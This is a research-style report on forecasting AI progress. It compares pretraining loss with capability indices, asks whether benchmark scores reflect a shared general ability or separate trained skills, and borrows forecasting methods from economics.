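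Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, pair the loss with Anthropic's capability index. Like Epoch AI's index, it scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

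| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher. The frontier usually gains 13 points a year, so each gap is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

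Loss still has some predictive value. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both models without reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. A forecaster who knew only the losses would have ranked those two correctly but badly underestimated o3.

Kaplan also objects to loss as a limit because a company could change its reported number by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity. Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic called this possibly "a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Larsen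 and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a broader scheme. They add that companies would keep finding better algorithms during the cap and could catch up quickly once it ended.

The biggest difficulty for forecasting is that loss fell faster in 2026 without a matching acceleration in the capability indices. If every fall of 0.028 in loss corresponded to a gain of 10 index points, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the recent pace would add about 56 points a year, but the frontier on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14. Two models are a weak basis for a conversion rate, but a better estimate would not easily close a gap this large. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output. Reasoning at length raises benchmark scores but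 does not lower perplexity, so a model with better pretraining could gain less from it.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five to six months at the recent pace, or in about three years at the earlier one. These estimates don't identify which abilities would appear. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's scale.

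## Why do scores rise together, and will they go on doing so?

Benchmark scores could rise together because one general ability drives them all, or because AI companies pay to improve many separate abilities at once. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. Training a model on one kind of task often improves its scores on others, though usually by less, and in one experiment it lowered them. Scores will probably keep rising together while companies spend money across many fields, and could diverge if companies narrow their spending.

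### Deep and contingent explanations

Greg Burnham describes two possibilities, the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Raising that ability is the only thing developers can do, and it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. They work on all of them because customers want models that can handle many kinds of task.

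AI has progressed both on single tasks and across many tasks at once. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for over a century, as Krakauer describes. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear without any general ability if each test used many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. Applied to AI, Thomson's idea falls between Burnham's two worlds. Training on coding would help with mathematics to the extent that both need the same small skills,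 such as checking intermediate results.

### Why the data look the same either way

Suppose companies improve their models at mathematics and at recognising images by one logit a year each, using separate teams and separate data. Individual models deviate from each trend at random, typically by half a logit. Although the two skills are unrelated, they correlate at 0.84 among models released evenly over four years. Among models released within the same six months, they correlate at only 0.08. With four such skills, the first principal component would explain 88% of the variance over the four years and 31% within the six months. The lowest possible figure is 25%.

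Comparing only models of the same age does not fully solve the problem, because a company with a larger budget can buy more training data for every skill, so its models will tend to score higher on every benchmark. In the equation that both forecasting approaches use, the shared factor $F_m$ is a real property of the model in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is an average of separate skills that happen to have risen together. We cannot tell from the scores alone which description is right.

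The jump in progress after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 is equally ambiguous. A new training method may have raised one general ability, or companies may have applied it to many fields in turn.

### Burnham's component analysis

Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Most model-benchmark pairs had no score. He filled each gap with a weighted average, in logits, of the five most similar models' scores, then ran a principal component analysis.

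The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond among the dozen benchmarks that mattered most. Some studies of other collections found two-thirds to three-quarters. The share may be lower here because Epoch AI's collection includes videos, computer use and a factory-building game. Filling in missing scores probably raised the share, because scores estimated from similar models miss any strength those models lack.

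The second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (office work in a simulated software firm), OSWorld and the factory game, and negative weights to two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague pointed out to Burnham that it picked out Claude models. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore seems to separate models by company rather than by capability.

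Burnham took this as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the result also fits a world in which a strong general ability accounts for most of a model's performance and company priorities add a little. The second component doesn't show how far Claude's mathematics would have fallen behind if Anthropic had done no work on it.

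The pattern has partly persisted. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models of nearly every generation score higher on an index of software benchmarks than on the general index. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Anthropic could have paid for more mathematics training, or the models' general ability could have raised their mathematics scores, but telling which would require knowing Anthropic's training budget.

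### Has the shared factor weakened?

If companies specialise, the shared factor should, over time, explain less of the variation between models. Krakauer tested this on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with 42% of the scores available. For the main comparison, he divided the models into four periods and ran a principal component analysis for each, using scores on MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval.

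| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the shared factor peaked while every company followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then weakened as companies tried different designs, reasoning methods and tools.

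The last figure, 64%, is based on only four models and is too weak to support much. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to see what chance alone would produce, the first component reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that high more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with no shared factor, and probably also with one as strong as before, so Krakauer calls the result descriptive. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight and seven models, and part of it could come from saturation, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as ever.

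A second method shows almost no sign of a fall. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share at each step. It stayed above 90% throughout, peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This method has the opposite weakness. The early models remain in the data, and the large gap between them and the newest ones dominates the result, so a real fall in the share among recent models would hardly show.

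Krakauer also controlled for time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing only the deviations from it. The analysis covered 19 models and five benchmarks, the fifth being GPQA Diamond. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. So the general rise over time explains only part of the shared factor. The 77% is an upper estimate of what remains, because scores follow S-curves and a straight line doesn't remove all of the common trend. It also includes the effect of differences in budget and model size, which exist in both of Burnham's worlds.

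Finally, Krakauer removed the shared factor (the first component) and looked for groups of benchmarks that were still correlated. The two hard reasoning tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, which he describes as tests of execution, correlated at 0.53. Correlations between the two groups were strongly negative, such as −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer concludes that models gain one kind of skill partly at the expense of the other.

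Most of that apparent trade-off is a mathematical effect of removing the first component. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, removing it leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not any skills compete. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping could still be real, but it concerns only the remaining 10% of the variance, and it was unstable. The leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer found no second factor distinguishable from chance in any test.

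### Does training on one task improve others?

Researchers can test whether training a model on one kind of task improves its performance on others, which correlations between scores cannot show. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026 using reinforcement learning.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing, but no software engineering. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% on 40 similar held-out tasks, from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line. In percentage points, the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about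 a third as large as the gain on office tasks, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 about a sixth.

The trained model had picked up different working habits. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, compared with 38% for the original model, and added about 112 lines of code per attempt, compared with 416. Checking one's work is useful in both office work and programming, the kind of overlap Thomson had in mind. The results call for caution because the researchers ran the training once, give no confidence intervals, cannot tell how much came from imitating the stronger model, and work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

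*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports stronger transfer on an unusual task, in which a model predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Training only on command-line data raised scores by 14.2 points for the command line, 11.8 for web search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5.0 for calls to outside tools. The gains outside the command line appeared within the first ten training steps. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model learned general knowledge of how systems behave. A simpler possibility is that the model had no practice at this kind of prediction and first learned what the task required, which was the same in all four fields.

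Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compares rewards from a program that checks answers, as in mathematics, with rewards from a model trained on human preferences. In its experiments, training on open-ended conversation with preference-based rewards also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training with checked answers improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far lower. A company that concentrates on mathematics might therefore fall behind in conversation, while one that concentrates on conversation would still improve at mathematics.

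In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. As success in the training environment rose, success in the others fell. Training on Sokoban reduced success elsewhere less than training in the household did, even though the household is more realistic. Models trained on Sokoban also did better in the laboratory than models trained in the household, although household tasks look much more like laboratory tasks. The effect of training seemed to depend on how much information the model had to process at each step and how far ahead it had to plan. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment and letting the model reason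 step by step both limited the losses.

The two agent experiments differ in several ways. Mehta and colleagues used a much larger model and 27 categories of task, while Liu and colleagues used a small model and a single environment. Variety in training probably helps, but no experiment here tested its effect alone. None used a frontier model, so how much transfer occurs at the frontier remains a guess.

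### What happens if spending slows or shifts?

AI companies spend heavily on training material for specific fields. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, relays an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the leading developers' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026, and that a single high-quality software engineering task can cost over $10,000. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports that Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce and grade training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

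Burnham considers such spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component is. If training in one field improved all the others equally, companies would have little reason to pay both doctors and lawyers. But they might also pay for varied training because it teaches general skills, so the spending alone does not settle the question.

A simple model shows how much depends on transfer between fields. Suppose companies train models in ten fields, and scores in each rise by one logit a year. Training in each field raises its own score by $d$ logits a year and each of the other nine scores by a fixed fraction $s$ of that amount, so $d(1 + 9s) = 1$. Now suppose companies stop spending on one field and continue spending on the rest.

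| Transfer between any two fields ($s$) | Direct gain per field ($d$) | Yearly rise in the field without funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (contingent) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100% (deep) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Even 10% transfer between fields would keep the neglected field rising at nearly half its old rate, because it would benefit a little from each of the nine others. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since training in several fields may teach the same habit, which a model only needs to learn once. Still, scores can keep moving together without near-complete transfer.

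If companies halved their spending everywhere and the gains halved too, scores in all ten fields would rise half as fast under either explanation. The two explanations predict different results when spending shifts between fields. If companies moved money from chemistry into coding, chemistry would still improve at nearly the old pace under the deep explanation but would stall under the contingent one. Under the deep explanation, a new model would also be fairly good at a task that no developer had thought about, whereas under the contingent one somebody would have to pay for work on that task first.

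Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to covering every field with training data, and developers have the resources to keep going. But if scores rise together mainly because developers train on many fields, general progress would continue only as long as revenue and investment paid for it, and training in one field would do little to improve performance in others.

### A benchmark that nobody trained for

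Burnham suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training. If scores on it follow general capability, that supports the deep explanation. But he notes that outsiders do not know what companies include in training. He also notes that benchmarks tend to become well known when the best models do badly on them, so the unusual ones that people hear about will make transfer look weaker than it is.

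The closest attempt uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played the opening part of the game up to 30 times, took notes, and tried to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible. An expert human completed 20. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower and did not improve with practice. Their scores were only modestly better than those of models from a year earlier, although the best score on the general index had risen by more than ten points since GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material they are trained on.

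Within three months, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players skip most of the strategy the test was meant to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models have on average outperformed the median human since Astra's release. Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two.

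This fits the deep explanation fairly well, since a big general advance carried over to an obscure game. It would also fit the contingent explanation if companies had started training models on long strategy games, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. Epoch AI reports that frontier models also improved quickly at the card game *Slay the Spire*. They could barely win earlier in 2026, but by the autumn they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

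Scores on unfamiliar tasks also depend heavily on the set-up. On *Earthborne Rangers*, making models summarise their earlier work sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. The gap is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles released in March 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard tools and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is also now a poor test of transfer, because OpenAI advertises the score in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and companies have a strong incentive to train for results they advertise.

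A better test would use several unusual benchmarks that their designers keep secret. The designers would fit a curve relating older models' scores on these benchmarks to their general index values, then use it to predict new models' scores before testing them. Epoch AI already plots scores on *Earthborne Rangers*, a public benchmark, against the index. In a deep world, new models from every company would score close to the predictions on most of the secret benchmarks. In a contingent world, their scores would fall below the predictions, then jump once the benchmarks became public and companies began to train for them.

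## When does the shared factor matter more than the details of a task?

The shared factor matters more when a forecast looks more than a year or so ahead, covers many benchmarks at once, or concerns a benchmark with little history. The details of a task matter more when a forecast looks only a few months ahead, concerns a benchmark near its ceiling, or compares benchmarks with each other. Most of this follows from a short calculation about forecast errors.

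### Splitting the error in two

A forecast for one benchmark can be wrong for two reasons. General progress may be faster or slower than the forecaster expected, which affects every benchmark. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that progress could speed up if AI systems contribute to AI research. The forecaster may also misjudge something specific to the benchmark, such as faulty questions or a company that trains hard for it.

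After $h$ years, the error on benchmark $b$, in logits, is

$$e_b = h\varepsilon + u_b$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the forecast growth rate of the shared factor, and $u_b$ is the error that comes from the benchmark's own details. Every benchmark has the same $\varepsilon$ and a different $u_b$. For simplicity, all loadings are 1 and the two kinds of error are unrelated. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_u$, the shared part of the variance is

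$$\frac{\sigma_F^2h^2}{\sigma_F^2h^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

The shared error grows with time. A forecaster who overestimates growth by half a logit a year will be too high by half a logit after one year and by a full logit after two. The task-specific error stays the same size, because a faulty question affects the score as much after one year as after two.

The table uses illustrative values of 0.6 logits a year for $\sigma_F$ and 0.8 logits for $\sigma_u$.

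| Horizon | Typical error, one benchmark (logits) | Shared part of variance, one benchmark | Shared part of variance, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.85 | 12% | 58% |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 36% | 85% |
| 2 years | 1.44 | 69% | 96% |
| 3 years | 1.97 | 84% | 98% |

For one benchmark, the shared and task-specific errors are equal in size after 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3 years. For the average of ten benchmarks, they are equal after only five months, because the task-specific errors partly cancel and the shared error does not. A higher loading has the same effect as a longer horizon, so for a benchmark with a loading of 2, the shared factor accounts for 69% of the error variance after one year.

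Economists know this effect of averaging well. Granger (1987), in *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors*, pointed out that common factors can largely determine a total even if they matter very little for each component. Someone who studies the components one by one may miss the common factors. In the table, a forecaster who checked six-month forecasts for a single benchmark would attribute 88% of the variance to task details, and would be badly prepared to forecast the average of ten.

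### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The value of 0.6 for $\sigma_F$ lies between two estimates based on the ECI. The interval around the index's trend implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points a year, or roughly 0.2 logits a year on a benchmark as steep as FrontierMath. But the trend's slope rose from about 6 to 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, and a forecaster who missed a change that large would be wrong by 1.4 logits a year. With $\sigma_u$ at 0.8, the shared part would overtake the task-specific part after more than three years under the smaller estimate and after about seven months under the larger. The answer therefore depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks another such change is.

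The shared part also depends on whether errors in the growth rate persist. If growth is too high one year and too low the next, the errors partly cancel and their variance rises in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$. The shared part at two years would then be 53% instead of 69%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the task-specific error stays fixed. A company can train for a benchmark year after year, so that scores on it move further from the general trend. If each benchmark's own growth rate is uncertain by 0.6 logits a year, on top of the fixed error, the shared part is 26% after one year and 41% after two, and it never exceeds 50%. This version would be more accurate in Burnham's contingent world than in his deep one.

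### Why ten forecasts are not ten independent bets

Because every benchmark has the same $\varepsilon$, forecast errors on different benchmarks are correlated. With loadings of 1, the correlation between two errors equals the shared fraction of the variance, which is 0.36 after one year and 0.69 after two. The average of ten one-year forecasts has a typical error of 0.65 logits, compared with 0.32 if the errors were independent. Ten forecasts are therefore about as informative as 2.4 independent ones at one year, and 1.4 at two years.

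The correlation between forecast errors has a large effect on the chance that models pass several thresholds together. Suppose a forecaster sets a threshold on each benchmark at the median forecast, so that models have a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying these chances gives the second column of the table below, which is right only if the errors are independent. To allow for the correlation, the forecaster calculates the chance of passing each threshold given a value of $\varepsilon$, multiplies those chances, and averages the result over all possible values of $\varepsilon$.

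| Thresholds | Chance of passing all, independent errors | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 17% |

By symmetry, the chances of passing none are the same. At two years, models pass all ten thresholds or miss all ten about a third of the time, which a forecaster who treats the benchmarks as independent would think almost impossible.

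The gap is still wide when models are likely to pass each threshold. If they have an 80% chance of passing each of ten thresholds in a year, the chance of passing all ten is 11% with independent errors and 31% with correlated ones. This affects anyone who defines a milestone, such as "AI can do the job of a software engineer", as a list of benchmark scores that models must all reach. Correlation instead lowers the chance of passing at least one threshold, from 99.9% to 95% at one year for ten thresholds at 50% each.

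If Cybench and OSWorld have the same loading on the shared factor, general progress raises the best score on both by the same amount in logits. An error in forecasting general progress then cancels out when predicting which benchmark will have the higher best score next year. Only task-specific errors remain, so a better forecast of general progress does not help.

### What economists learned about totals and components

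Economists face a similar choice when they forecast a total such as national output or a firm's sales. They can forecast it directly, or forecast each industry or product and add up the results. In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches challenged the usual preference for components. According to Zellner's *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (2009), they had two cases in which an equation for the total explained more than the equations for its parts. The economist Robert Solow remarked that this went against one of his profession's "deep-seated prejudices".

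Data on components contain all the information in the total and more, but they are also full of errors, which partly cancel when added up. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence since 1960, and most of the empirical studies it cites favour forecasting components. One study of 96 firms found that models of separate business segments predicted sales and profits better than models of whole firms. Another review found components better except when the detailed data were missing or unreliable. Many new AI benchmarks fit that exception because they have only a handful of scores, from testers who used different tools.

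High correlation between components is also not enough to favor forecasting from a shared factor. In one of the studies Hyndman and colleagues cite, researchers paired series from a forecasting competition and found that adding up separate forecasts worked especially well when the two series were highly correlated. Correlated series move together in past data too, so each one's history already contains much of the shared trend.

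Similarity among the components may matter more. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared equations for employment in 40 British industries. One equation for the total did marginally better than separate equations within manufacturing, but separate equations did much better across all 40 industries. An average of several coding benchmarks may be more like the manufacturing industries, and an average that mixes coding, images and board games more like the full set of 40.

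Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, worked out when a total gives a more precise estimate than a sample of its components. The advantage grows with the number of components and with how closely they move together. It shrinks if the components respond differently to the same cause, or if their responses change over time. They warn that totals have little appeal for someone who has nearly all the detailed data. Benchmark forecasters have the detailed scores, which is a reason to use an index alongside each benchmark's own results, not in place of them.

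A strong relationship in aggregate data can also mislead people about the parts. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, studied how much American manufacturers in four industries spent on research relative to their output. Past growth explained only 2 to 4% of the variation among firms within an industry, but 99% of the variation across the four industry averages, where its estimated effect was about 20 to 50 times as large. The probable reason is something that all firms in an industry share and that is correlated with growth. Four averages are very few, but Pakes found no sign that firms in different industries responded differently to growth, so the industry figure would have been badly wrong for any single firm. A forecaster should therefore estimate each AI benchmark's loading on the shared factor from that benchmark's own scores, because a slope fitted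 to averages may not apply to it.

### How factor models forecast the economy

Common-factor forecasts of AI resemble a method that James Stock and Mark Watson developed for economic data in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002). The forecaster calculates the first few principal components of a large set of series, then fits a linear equation that predicts one series from those components and, if useful, from that series' own past values. Stock and Watson prove that as the number of series and the length of the history both grow, the forecast becomes as good as one made using the true factors.

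Forecasting from shared factors also works in practice. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson reduced 215 economic series to a few indexes and used them to forecast eight monthly American series 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Over 1970–1998, these forecasts beat those based only on each series' own history.

AI forecasters cannot assume the same success. Economists had decades of monthly data, but the trend in frontier models covers only a few years. The proof also applies only to factors that do not drift without limit, and AI capability has risen almost without a pause. Economists usually handle this by forecasting changes instead of levels, which would leave AI forecasters with even fewer observations.

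Stock and Watson's method still works when loadings drift a little, as long as the drifts are mostly unrelated across series, but it does not allow for "wholesale shifts" that alter many loadings at once. They suggest that such a shift is probably better described as a change in the factors themselves. Reasoning training seems to have changed both the shared factor and the loadings. It raised general capability, but it raised mathematics and coding more than many other skills, so a curve relating an older index to a mathematics benchmark would have given forecasts that were too low.

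### Which conditions favour which approach?

The table lists the main conditions. They can conflict, for example in a two-year forecast for a benchmark that is close to its ceiling.

| Condition | Favours a common-factor forecast | Favours a bottom-up forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than a year or so | A few months |
| The benchmark's own history | A few scores, mostly low | Two years of scores in the middle of the range |
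| Range of models | Several generations and sizes | Rivals of the same age |
| Position on the curve | The steep middle | Near the ceiling |
| Training method | Stable, or changing in a way that helps most tasks alike | Changing in a way that helps some tasks much more |
| What the forecast is for | An average of many benchmarks | One benchmark, or the gap between two |

The shared factor matters less near a benchmark's ceiling, because the same change in logits moves the score by fewer percentage points there. If the forecast is 50%, an error of 0.6 logits in shared growth moves it to 35% or 65%, while mistaking a 90% ceiling for 100% makes it 5 points too high. If the forecast is 95%, the same growth error moves it to 91% or 97%, while the ceiling mistake makes it 9.5 points too high. Krakauer found that scores on major benchmarks all rose between 2020 and 2025 but passed 90% at different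 times, so at any date, task details matter more for some benchmarks than for others.

A change of training method does not automatically favour either approach. *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) shows that if the parameters shift just as a forecast is made, all the methods it compares become less accurate, but their ranking stays the same. A trend extended in August 2024, whether for one benchmark or for an index, would have missed the effect of reasoning models. Afterwards, an index can register a general shift from the first few new models, since each has scores on many benchmarks, but it misses a shift in a single benchmark's own loading, which that benchmark's history shows.

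### Making the two levels agree

A forecaster can use both approaches and then reconcile the results. If the index implies that ten benchmarks will gain 1.5 logits on average next year, but separate forecasts for those benchmarks average 1.0, at least one of the two averages must be wrong.

Hyndman and colleagues take forecasts at every level and adjust them by least squares, which here means changing the eleven numbers as little as possible until they add up. With $m$ components, each one gets an equal share of the gap between the total and their sum:

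$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{\hat{Y} - \sum_j \hat{y}_j}{m+1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the original forecast of the total, $\hat{y}_i$ is the original forecast for component $i$, and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the adjusted one. Each benchmark forecast rises by 5/11, or 0.45 logits, and the average becomes 1.45.

That result is very close to the index forecast because the weights depend only on the number of components, not on each forecast's past accuracy. This is reasonable only if errors add up in the same way as the data. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, address the problem of estimating how the errors vary together. Cobb (2017), in *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components*, instead weights each forecast by its reliability. If the index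 forecast and the ten separate forecasts are equally reliable, Cobb's method averages the two totals, which gives 1.25 logits per benchmark.

Hyndman and colleagues tested their method on the number of nights Australians spent travelling within the country, broken down by purpose, state, and whether the area was a capital city. The table shows the average percentage error over forecasts one to eight quarters ahead.

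| Level | From the total down | From the components up | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Purpose of travel (4 series) | 16.2% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Purpose and state (28 series) | 41.1% | 31.0% | 32.8% |
| City or elsewhere (56 series) | 50.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

Forecasting from the total was the most accurate method only for the total itself, and only by a small margin. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage because it split the national forecast by fixed historical shares, whereas a common-factor forecast of AI gives each benchmark its own curve. Hyndman and colleagues also note that their components were easy to forecast because they had strong trends and seasonal patterns, and that forecasting from components would do worse with noisier data.

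Reconciliation can make forecasts more accurate as well as more consistent, according to *Forecast Reconciliation*, a review by Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2023). But it can also make good forecasts worse. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* reports that forecasts improve the most for series where they were originally poor, and get worse for some other series. A forecaster with an unusually good model of one benchmark may want to leave that forecast unreconciled.

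### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines the approaches earlier, when the forecaster estimates each benchmark's growth rate. *Multilevel Linear Models*, a textbook chapter, illustrates partial pooling with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling gives every county the state average. No pooling estimates each county only from its own houses, which is unreliable for a county with two measurements. Partial pooling gives estimates between these two, and moves those for counties with the fewest measurements furthest towards the state average.

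For benchmarks, the pooled growth rate is

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\,b_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,\bar{b}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $b_{\text{own}}$ is the growth rate from the benchmark's own scores, $\bar{b}$ is the average across benchmarks, $s$ is the standard error of $b_{\text{own}}$, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true growth rates between benchmarks. If the benchmark's own estimate is precise, $w$ is close to 1 and the forecast is nearly bottom-up. If benchmarks all grow at similar rates, $w$ is close to 0 and the forecast relies on the shared trend.

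Suppose a benchmark's scores have been rising by 2.4 logits a year, the average for other benchmarks is 1.4, $\tau$ is 0.5, and each score has a random error of 0.4 logits. The best score now is 50%, and a new score arrives every three months.

| History | Weight on own growth rate | Pooled rate (logits a year) | Forecast one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (3 scores) | 16% | 1.56 | 83% |
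| 1 year (5 scores) | 49% | 1.89 | 87% |
| 2 years (9 scores) | 85% | 2.25 | 90% |

The benchmark's own trend would give 92% in every row, and the average trend 80%. Two years of history are far more than twice as informative as one, because the standard error of a slope falls quickly as the dates spread out.

Tests with real scores show the same benefit from a benchmark's own data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted ten hidden scores on each of 23 benchmarks that had at least 30 scores. The other benchmarks' scores were available throughout, but the prediction intervals still narrowed as the number of revealed scores from the benchmark itself rose from 5 to 20.

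Pooling also limits overfitting, or fitting a model to noise. Separate straight lines for 41 benchmarks require estimating 82 numbers, while a common growth rate with 41 starting levels requires 42. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves more generally that the complexity of separate models grows with the number of series, while the complexity of a single model fitted to all of them stays constant. A single model can, in principle, match the forecasts of separate ones even if the series are not alike, though it may need to be more complex than a straight line.

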